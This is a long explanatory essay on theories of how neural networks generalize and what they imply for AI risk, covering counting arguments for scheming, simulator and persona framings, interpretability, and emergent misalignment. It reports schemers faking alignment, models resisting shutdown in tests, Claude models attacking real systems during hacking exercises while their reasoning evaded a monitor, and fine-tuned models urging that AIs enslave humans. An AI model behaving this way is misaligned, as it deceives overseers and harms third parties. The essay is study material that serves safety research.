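A single unit is enough to show this. It takes one bit x and outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw w and b at random from the same bell curve, centred on zero.

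| Function | Output for x = 0 | Output for x = 1 | Share of the four functions | Probability with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Copy x | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Reverse x | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Each constant function is three times as likely as either of the others, because b affects both outputs and so they tend to agree.

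For a larger network, let P(f) be the probability that random starting weights produce the function f. Suppose we draw weights again and again and keep only the networks that fit the training set S. Among those, a function f that fits has probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the sum of P(g) over every function g that fits. All 2⁹²⁴ functions are still candidates in the ten-bit example, but they are no longer equally likely.

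In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights for small networks with seven input bits. Every function that came up often was simple. They measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and estimating how well the string compresses.

This didn't establish that the preference for simple functions makes trained networks generalize, since some other property of networks might be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the preference. They again used seven input bits, trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks got every one right, and tested them on the other 64. Each unit in the networks applied an S-shaped function called tanh. With tanh,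 drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They compared networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8, and a learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training rows.

The random learner did no better than chance. When the true function was simple, the networks with the stronger preference made clearly fewer mistakes than those with the weaker one. When it was very complex, both did badly.

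A fairly small change in the preference matters so much because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the networks with the stronger preference, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), and the two cancel:

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

Simple and complex functions then get similar shares of the total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely as functions of complexity 20. The networks with the weaker preference still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complex functions.

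Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, but in these experiments it found each function about as often as random drawing would. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, where drawing the starting weights from a wider range also led to more mistakes. All of these were fairly simple networks that sorted inputs into classes. For models like GPT-4, Mingard and colleagues expect other biases from the training procedure to matter a good deal.

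Weighting functions by P(f) removes the absurd result and correctly predicts that networks will generalize when the true rule is simple. But the argument for scheming still needs evidence that P(f) is high for schemers, and these experiments don't provide it because none of them involved goals.

### Counting programs

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that he counts programs, written as infinite strings of bits, rather than functions. A program ℓ bits long fixes only the first ℓ bits of a string, so a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all strings begin with it. A program ten bits shorter than another is therefore at the start of 1,024 times as many strings. Counting strings thus gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does.

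Belrose objected that gradient descent works very differently from Solomonoff induction, so conclusions about one needn't apply to the other. It is fair to ask for evidence that they do, and Mingard and colleagues provide some for small networks, whose preference for simple functions has roughly the same form as Solomonoff induction's.

Belrose and Pope also parody the length argument. In this parody, a network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker than the other one, because such a program would still have to store the training answers. For the addition network, storing 992 sums at about 14 bits each would take about 14,000 bits, and a program that adds can be far shorter. A schemer doesn't need to store the answers, since it can work them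 out the same way an aligned model does.

This difference between an overfitted network and a schemer mattered in an exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why an AI would steer toward anything except what its developers trained it to steer toward, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the writer Zack Davis objected that this argument would also rule out things that work. For example, assistants follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover.

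Davis, who doesn't deny that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, also described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new games, but the agent learned the intended one.

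Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered that moving the coin works because an agent that merely goes right will miss it, and training can then correct the agent. But an agent that wanted to make everything black, and understood its situation well enough to scheme, would fetch the coin wherever it was, he argued, so training would never correct its goal. Davis had grudgingly given the essay's main point a +9 in a review, and lowered this to +1 because of Byrnes's argument.

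Byrnes accepts that the count is negligible evidence if models can't scheme in this way, and the coin-collecting agents certainly couldn't. Carlsmith points out that before a model understands that it is in training, a goal that leads it to neglect its task lowers its reward, so training pushes against that goal. Many of the goals on the list may therefore be gone by the time a model could scheme.

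### How long is the description of a goal?

If the training data can't decide between two goals, the preference for simplicity might. Suppose each possible goal g has a description of ℓ(g) bits, and no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. Then the sum of 2^(−ℓ(g)) over all goals can't exceed 1. If the aligned goal takes c bits and the programs are otherwise equally long, the odds of a schemer against an aligned model are

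Σ 2^(−ℓ(g)) / 2^(−c) ≤ 2^c

where the sum runs over the goals that would lead to scheming. Lengthening the list of goals can't raise the odds above this limit. A million goals need descriptions that average about 20 bits or more, which uses up the advantage of there being a million of them. The limit depends only on c. If c is 3, the odds can't be worse than 8 to 1, but if c is 50 they could be as bad as 10¹⁵ to 1.

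Byrnes imagines a near-extreme case, a program that contains only the words "the goal is" and takes its goal from whatever random bits come next. This program is shorter than one that also specifies helpfulness, and almost any goal it picked up would be a bad one.

The size of c depends on the language of description, the same difficulty that Ebtekar and colleagues faced with short programs. It is tiny if the language has a single word for "what the developers want" and enormous if the language has to build up human values from physics. So anyone who finds a language in which schemers' goals are short also has to show that training favours whatever is short in that language.

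Pre-training makes some descriptions short, because a large language model already has concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Carlsmith estimates that honesty takes up at most a million parameters in a model with a trillion. A schemer can't save those parameters, because it needs the same concepts to work out what its trainers want to see. The programs therefore differ only in which concept the model aims at. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but someone who has both concepts wouldn't obviously find it harder to pursue.

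Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, it could identify any one of them with 50 bits. On Carlsmith's rough assumption of one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. He concludes that the advantage is probably tiny.

This is right if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses. Carlsmith also considers that training might favour simplicity for its own sake. If it does so in the way Mingard and colleagues' networks do, a saving of 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰. So we can't tell from the lengths of the descriptions alone whether a 50-bit saving is negligible or overwhelming.

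Something else would then have to favour the aligned model. Carlsmith notes that if each step of training halved the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and a large run may have more than a million steps. But training can favour the aligned model over a schemer only if the two differ in some way that affects training. His best candidate for that difference is the extra thinking that scheming requires, such as checking whether it is safe to escape yet. Hubinger agrees that this counts against schemers but expects the effect to be weak, because developers build bigger models so that they can do more computation.

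A good outcome isn't guaranteed even if concepts that were important in training are easy to turn into goals, because this favors "get a high reward" as well as the goal the developers had in mind.

### What would turn a count into evidence

Counting can be good evidence when we count the actual outcomes of a process. We can estimate how likely a die is to land on six from a thousand rolls, even if the die is loaded. To do the same for goals, researchers could train many networks, from different random starts, on a task in which two goals earn exactly the same reward, as going right and fetching the coin did at first. They could then separate the two goals and count how many networks pursue each.

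To test the claim about length, they would have to say in advance which goal is shorter for that model and by how many bits. They could then make one of the concepts more familiar through pre-training, or weaken the preference for simplicity as Mingard and colleagues did, and check whether the proportions change as predicted. Hubinger describes the current disadvantage of aligned models as "some number of bits". He says 10 bits would be manageable but 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training, and he doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth. If an experiment found that 1 network in 1,000 had the intended goal, the disadvantage in that setting would be about 10 bits.

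The kind of goal matters as well as the number. Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favoured goals with short descriptions and nothing else mattered, a model that learned to collect gold coins might come to want to maximize hydrogen, because hydrogen is easy to specify. He doubts this would happen, and most stories about scheming involve a goal closer to the training task, such as wanting gold for ever. If the unintended goals found in experiments always resembled the task, that would suggest that the course of training matters more than the length of the goal's description.

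A capable schemer would spoil the experiment by pursuing the intended goal whenever it suspected a test. Hubinger expects traps to catch some early schemers but stop working as models get better at recognizing them. The clearest measurements will therefore come from models too weak to hide their goals. Researchers would need separate evidence that stronger models have the same preferences.

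## Simulation: is a language model only playing characters?

Arguments about scheming usually assume that a trained model has some goal of its own. In a 2022 essay, janus (a pseudonym shared by two people) questioned whether this assumption fits language models. They had spent a long time writing with the base model of GPT-3 and saw no sign that the model itself wanted anything. It wrote a villain's lines as readily as a hero's, and either character could disappear when the scene changed. They concluded that such a model is a simulator, and that any goals in its text belong to the characters.

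### A rule that carries text forward

To get a whole story from a base model, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

janus compares this rule with the laws of physics, which take the state of the world at one moment and give the probabilities for the next. Conway's Game of Life is a smaller example. It is a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The gliders move, but the rule itself doesn't go anywhere. In this comparison the model is the rule, and the people who appear in its text, which janus calls simulacra, are the gliders.

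People often attribute to the model what belongs to a character. According to janus, saying "GPT-3 got the question wrong" makes this mistake, because a different prompt might have produced a character who got it right. Similarly, a failed exam reflects on the student and not on the laws of physics, even though those laws governed the movement of the student's pen.

The essay's central claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any level of competence up to its own. The argument combines an older claim in alignment, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, with the idea that a good enough predictor can predict any such agent. A better predictor needn't produce cleverer characters, because it also has to predict the foolish ones accurately.

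All this depends on the model really having prediction as its objective. Training might produce a network with a different objective, and janus left that possibility open.

### How the predictions have fared

GPT-3's scores depended heavily on its prompt. In results janus collected, presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised accuracy by 400%, and reordering the worked examples in a prompt raised some benchmark scores by up to 30%. The simulation framing explains this well, since each prompt sets up a different document or character, and some are better at the task than others. But these results existed before janus wrote, so they inspired the framing more than they tested it. Post-training weakens the effect by fixing one competent character in advance, so users of an assistant rarely need to invent an expert for it to play.

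janus also expected tests made of questions and short answers to understate what a base model can do. If a document looks like the work of someone who would get the answer wrong, the best prediction is a wrong answer. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had made the same complaint, compared such tests to giving a superintelligent alien an IQ test while it is drunk and playing eight games of chess.

On this view, a model should do better if it can work through a problem in writing, so that each step becomes part of the input for the next. This prediction has held up very well, and not only for base models. Current assistants write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Gray's small network solved far fewer problems when it couldn't write out intermediate results. However, reward training now teaches models to reason at length, so their success doesn't show that they are simulating somebody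 who thinks.

The most distinctive prediction is that a base model won't act to make its own text easier to predict. In pre-training, all the text comes from outside the model, so its guess at one position never becomes part of the text at the next, and it can't lower its loss by producing an easy continuation. If the model were instead an agent that wanted to predict well, we should expect it to steer every story towards something monotonous, such as a long list of zeros.

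One commenter pointed out that pre-training doesn't optimize only for the next word. In a Transformer, later positions use numbers that the network computed at earlier ones, so training shapes the computation at the fifth word partly by how much it helps at the fiftieth. This trains the network to compute useful things early, but not to write different words, because the words in the training text are fixed.

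Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, as a pure predictor would, because once a sentence has appeared five times in a row, a sixth is a good prediction. Such repetition is therefore not a counterexample. A model that steered toward monotonous text would have to overestimate the probability of that text, which would raise its loss on real text. None of the essay's critics pointed to a base model that does this.

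Some readers drew conclusions that the essay doesn't support. Oliver Habryka, one of its main critics, has seen people infer from it that language models can't surpass humans, or that larger models will only be more faithful copies of people and so no more dangerous. janus argued almost the opposite, that something able to predict everyone is more formidable than anyone it predicts. janus's example was the Decision Transformer, a network that can learn from records of random play and then, when prompted for a high score, play far better than the players in those records.

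### Does anything inside the model run a simulation?

Habryka takes the word "simulator" to mean that the network contains a model of the writer or the world and steps it forward in time. He doubts that it does, because some text can't be predicted that way. For example, a hash function scrambles a message into a code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page shows a code followed by the message it came from. The author started with the message, computed the code and pasted the two in the opposite order. The model has to predict the message from the code, and simulating the author doesn't help, because the author never had to reverse the hash. If the message is a random string of 100 bits, finding it by trial and error takes about 2⁹⁹ attempts on average.

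No model can do that, but the example shows that predicting a text can require abilities that its writer never needed. Habryka also notes that people who play a part do much more than simulate someone. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period and about which scenes will be hard, and the character does neither.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, replied that this misreads the essay. The simulation is the text evolving one token at a time, and the essay makes no claim about how the network computes each step. Weather forecasting has a similar distinction. Traditional programs produce a plausible sequence of days by dividing the atmosphere into cells and calculating the physics of each. DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, also produces a plausible sequence but doesn't follow the physical process.

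Habryka then asked what the framing rules out if it is only about the text, since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, also follows a game from one state to the next. Steiner answered that AlphaZero can't take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games partway through and play as Carlsen would. A base model can continue in the style of whatever it is given, because it learned to match its data rather than to win.

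Another defender offered a rule of thumb for predicting what a base model will write, which is to work out which real process most likely produced the text so far and then what that process would produce next. The rule fails when the process used information that the model can't work out, such as the factors of a huge number. Habryka objected that the rule merely restates the training task. It is also a poor guide to assistants, since they draw on more knowledge than any real writer has.

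janus later described the essay as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and thought that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. Read that way, the framing is useful for avoiding a mistake, that of treating one character's conduct as the whole model's. But then it tells us little about what the network computes, or about what further training will do to it.

### When the model's own output gets a score

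The argument that a base model won't steer its text depends on the training text coming from outside the model. janus contrasts this with image generators trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. One such generator always draws anime characters in poses that hide their hands, because it draws hands badly. The generator produces the pictures that the second network evaluates, so it can do better by avoiding difficult ones.

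Reward training has the same feature. It also treats uncertainty differently. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a model gives heads the probability p. Its expected loss as a predictor is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. If a grader instead awards one point for each correct guess, the model's expected score is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. A predictor does best by matching the coin, while a model that is trained on the score does best by always saying heads.

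The assistants that people use have had both kinds of training, so the essay's reasons for expecting no steering don't apply to them. An assistant might still behave like a character in a simulation, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### The Assistant as a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Nature* in 2023. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can say what the character believes or wants without attributing beliefs and wants to the network. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. When a chatbot plays, nothing forces it to have chosen. If we run its last reply again, it may name a different object, which also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore picture the model as holding many possible characters at once:

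p(next token | text) = Σ P(c | text) p(next token | text, c)

The sum runs over characters c, and each line of the conversation makes some of them less likely.

In the 2025 essay "the void", nostalgebraist argued that developers had left the Assistant character badly underspecified. They had asked base models to continue dialogues with a helpful AI assistant before any such assistant existed for people to write about, so the models had to make up whatever the developers hadn't specified. Later models could draw on what people had written about earlier ones, including fears that AI would turn against its makers.

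One reader replied that training may not produce the character that developers describe. For example, assistants tend to say they wouldn't resist being shut down, but some have resisted in tests. The same reader proposed an experiment to test whether a vague description is to blame. Developers could train one model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote, and compare it with a second model trained on an invented character. If only the second model had such problems, that would suggest its character lacked detail.

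### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns these ideas into a theory of assistants. In this theory, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. The theory allows post-training to teach new skills, such as the format for using a tool, as long as the model learns them as things the Assistant can do.

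In its simplest form, each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If y is the trained reply to a prompt x, the probability of a character c changes according to Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) p(y | x, c)

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret. When a user asks about them, the assistant could learn to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers keep the secret, but "I don't know" is a lie. If honest characters start out 1,000 times as probable as dishonest ones, and a dishonest character is ten times as likely to tell this lie, four independent examples of it would make the dishonest character ten times as probable as the honest one. Real training is more complicated, and Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this picture goes beyond the evidence. But they predict that training an assistant on the lie would make it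 more willing to lie elsewhere.

Some odd behaviour fits the theory well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver to a customer in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea probably came from those stories.

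Experiments that change the pre-training text provide stronger evidence. According to Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This would be unexpected if post-training built the Assistant from nothing. The theory also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment.

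### What researchers found inside the networks

Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to write a layer's output h, whose numbers are called activations, approximately as a sum of simpler patterns, or features:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢfᵢ

For any text, most of the aᵢ are zero, so researchers can look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the post-trained model, which suggests that post-training preserves many features. Some of these features represent character traits. For instance, features for sarcasm and secrecy are active when people in ordinary text are sarcastic or secretive, and adding them to the activations makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too.

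Lu and colleagues found a single direction v in the activations that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant. They call it the Assistant axis. The Assistant is at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Researchers can push a model along the axis by changing its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Pushing a model away from the Assistant end of the axis can make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. Emotional conversations sometimes moved models in that direction without any intervention, and they then behaved less like assistants. The axis also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant, so post-training didn't create it.

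Post-training adds some new features. In one study, somewhat under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Across several studies, the new features often concern things assistants do, such as refusing requests. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much of the Assistant is inherited.

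These findings are good evidence that the Assistant consists largely of parts that pre-training built. They are weaker evidence that nothing else in the network has aims, because something else could use the same parts.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant character. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

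An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Users would be deceived in either case, but Bob would be answering honestly, so a tool that detects lying characters might miss the deception. One reader suggested training a detector on ordinary lies by the Assistant and checking whether it also catches the switch.

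A coin-flip experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote messages in which a user promises to give the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, such as a probability problem, and the other was among those it most dislikes. They cut off each message just before the result and had the model continue it. In one example, where heads meant the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favored the result that led to the preferred task in many of the 50 versions. The base model typically gave heads and tails about the same probability.

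The base model did what janus would expect, and the post-trained model clearly isn't a neutral predictor of the user's text. But we can't tell from this whether there is a shoggoth. The network may have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the model may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would want.

Programs such as AlphaZero show that reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to build on. Marks and colleagues expect assistants to reuse personas instead, because pre-training has already supplied ones that fit the tasks. This reason will weaken if developers do much more reward training, or train on tasks unlike anything people write about. Marks and colleagues didn't notice the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they don't rule out that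 it did.

### Could unhuman mistakes refute the theory?

Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make. Some have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the author, not the character. If someone in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. Either way, the novelist is trying to write the character. The mistake would count against the theory only if the novelist made it for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

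That is a reasonable distinction, but ignorance doesn't explain every case. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, and then said it was correct after all. The suggested explanation is that the model combined two conflicting ideas of the Assistant: someone who says no to trick questions and someone who knows arithmetic. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory, and we can attribute unhumanlike behaviour to ignorance, conflict or a bug, a single conversation can hardly count against it. A researcher commenting on the work made a similar complaint about the favourable evidence and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

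Adversarial strings, near-gibberish that makes a model comply with harmful requests, offer a better test. Researchers find them by searching for text that makes the reply open with agreement. The Assistant's character seems unlikely to include a weakness for such strings. Marks and colleagues think that the string exploits a bug in the network to produce the agreement, and that the model then continues in the way that best fits that opening. If so, replacing the opening with a refusal while leaving the string in place should usually restore the normal behaviour. If the model still complied, this explanation would be wrong, though the rest of the theory could still be right.

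The prediction about "I don't know" and "I can't say" tests the theory more directly, because it concerns the theory's main claim about how training changes an assistant. If training an assistant to give either answer had the same effect on its honesty elsewhere, the theory would lose much of its practical value.

### When the part has real consequences

Shanahan and colleagues rejected the inference that a model's threats and schemes are no more dangerous than an actor's if it is only playing a part. An actor's gun is safe because it is a prop, and pretending would not make a real gun safe. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a swindler and can send emails may take somebody's money even though it is only playing a role.

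In 2026, several models did harm while describing their surroundings as unreal. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

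In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Only two of the four models had described the real systems as simulated.

| Model | How it described the real systems | Effect of changing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Hints that they were real changed its reasoning much more than its actions |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, but always did when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real |
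| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Clear signs that it lacked permission greatly reduced its attacks |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but never simulated | Not tested |

The researchers looked most closely at Mythos 5. They showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only about 1% of the time. It could recognize the evidence but rarely did so during the task. This is a serious example of what janus noticed in GPT-3, that what a model seems to know depends on the surrounding text.

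The researchers also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. Adding hints that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the hints. When told plainly that the target was on the public internet, it always abandoned that line of attack, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Making the model doubt its false belief had little effect on what it did, so that belief can't be the whole explanation.

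A persona theorist could say that the prompt had cast Mythos 5 as a contestant in a hacking competition and that it stayed in character. This would fit how the model responded when researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. However, a system that had learned to finish its task no matter what might behave the same way. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a version of the model with more training on when to stop showed less biased reasoning.

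Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake also made one of the company's monitors less effective. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included in its input, and about half when the researchers removed it.

When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so we can't infer from this experiment how often they would act this way if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

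## Narrow fine-tuning: which framing expected bad code to lead to bad conduct?

If post-training picks out a character for a model to play, a little more training on the wrong examples might pick out a different one. Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI found something like this by accident. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to praise Nazis and give dangerous advice after they fine-tuned it only on code with security flaws. This is the original case of emergent misalignment, and it is a good test of framings because different framings suggest quite different results.

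### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for simple code, and the assistant supplies code that an attacker could exploit, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the data concerns politics, violence or AI.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team was studying how well models can describe themselves. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so the researchers started asking it about other things. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm. But when they asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins made with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband.

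To find out what caused this, the researchers varied the training data. A grading model scored every answer for alignment and coherence, and only coherent answers with very low alignment scores counted as misaligned. Evans (2025), the head of Truthful AI, gives the results for eight selected questions in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaw hidden from the user | Common (20%) |
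| The same kind of requests, answered with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Almost none |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests ("jailbroken") | Almost none |

On a larger set of questions, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate for the insecure-code model was only about 6%. One critic pointed out that the jailbroken model scored 5.2% on that set, so the rates alone barely distinguish the two models. But the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, unlike the jailbroken one.

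GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave more than GPT-4o. Evans suspects that the effect requires a model to understand why giving a beginner code with a hidden flaw is nasty.

### Bird names and other variants

Many other kinds of bad example have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurd advice. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder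 solos, and it became somewhat misaligned.

Another experiment involves identity more than malice. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes training a model to answer questions about birds by giving names that fell out of use after the nineteenth century. When asked for a recent invention, the model might then name the electric telegraph, and it sometimes expressed nineteenth-century views about women. This happened with only some language models, and the researchers don't yet know why.

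They also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. None of these facts identifies him on its own, but the model began calling itself Adolf Hitler and expressing his politics, which the training data did not include.

### What each framing suggests

| Framing | Expected effect of training on insecure code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Insecure answers to coding requests and little change elsewhere | Wrong |
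| Similarity-based interpolation | Worse answers to prompts that resemble the coding requests | Right that such prompts show the largest effect, wrong that others don't change |
| Simulation | A shift towards a character who would write such code | Right, if the character is malicious |
| Compression | Whichever change is cheapest to encode | Unclear until someone measures the cost |

These predictions are reconstructions, and nobody seems to have published any of them before the result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no theory or argument that predicted it. His team also described the experiment in a small survey without revealing the outcome, and the respondents didn't expect it.

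Even the simulation framing gives no clear prediction without hindsight. Many characters write insecure code, and most of them are just bad programmers, so someone using this framing could have expected GPT-4o to turn into either a careless beginner or a villain. The bird names support the framing better, because they suggest a nineteenth-century book and so leave less doubt about who is writing.

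### What researchers had published beforehand

The Waluigi effect, an idea from 2023, comes close to predicting emergent misalignment. It is named after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's games. As *thoughts on the waluigi effect* summarizes it, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to do the exact opposite. The original essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, explains this with the simulation framing. A villain can pretend to be good for a long time, but a good character has no reason to act like a villain, so a conversation can turn from Luigi to Waluigi but not back.

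A commenter showed with a small example that this doesn't make the turn inevitable. Suppose that Luigi always says A, that Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and that the two start out equally likely. After n A's in a row, the odds are

P(Waluigi) : P(Luigi) = 1 : 2ⁿ

After ten A's, the chance that the character is Waluigi is about one in a thousand, so a long run of good behaviour is evidence of a good character. But a single B rules out Luigi. This half of the example fits the insecure-code result well, because one act of sabotage can be stronger evidence about a character than many acts of help.

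The Waluigi effect itself fits the evidence less well. If training a model to be good makes the opposite behavior easier to elicit, models without such training should be much less prone to emergent misalignment. Evans reports that base models were more misaligned than post-trained ones when his team tested both in the same way. Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment at about the usual strength in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

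Another precursor is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training data that is missing from its prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of how fictional chatbots behave, without any examples of the behaviour. To the researchers' surprise, the models could then behave as described. This showed that a model can learn about a character through fine-tuning and then act like it. A model fine-tuned on insecure code would have to do the reverse and infer a character from examples of conduct. Truthful AI had seen something like this in January 2025, when a model trained on risky choices described itself as "bold". The group was still surprised a few weeks later when training on insecure code led to bad conduct more broadly.

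The ideas behind the persona explanation were published before February 2025, but researchers combined them only afterwards, so support for the explanation has to come from later experiments.

### Features that resemble villains

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from pre-training text, and proceeded as follows:

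1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased the most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether it suppressed them.
4. They read the texts that activated the ten most effective features.

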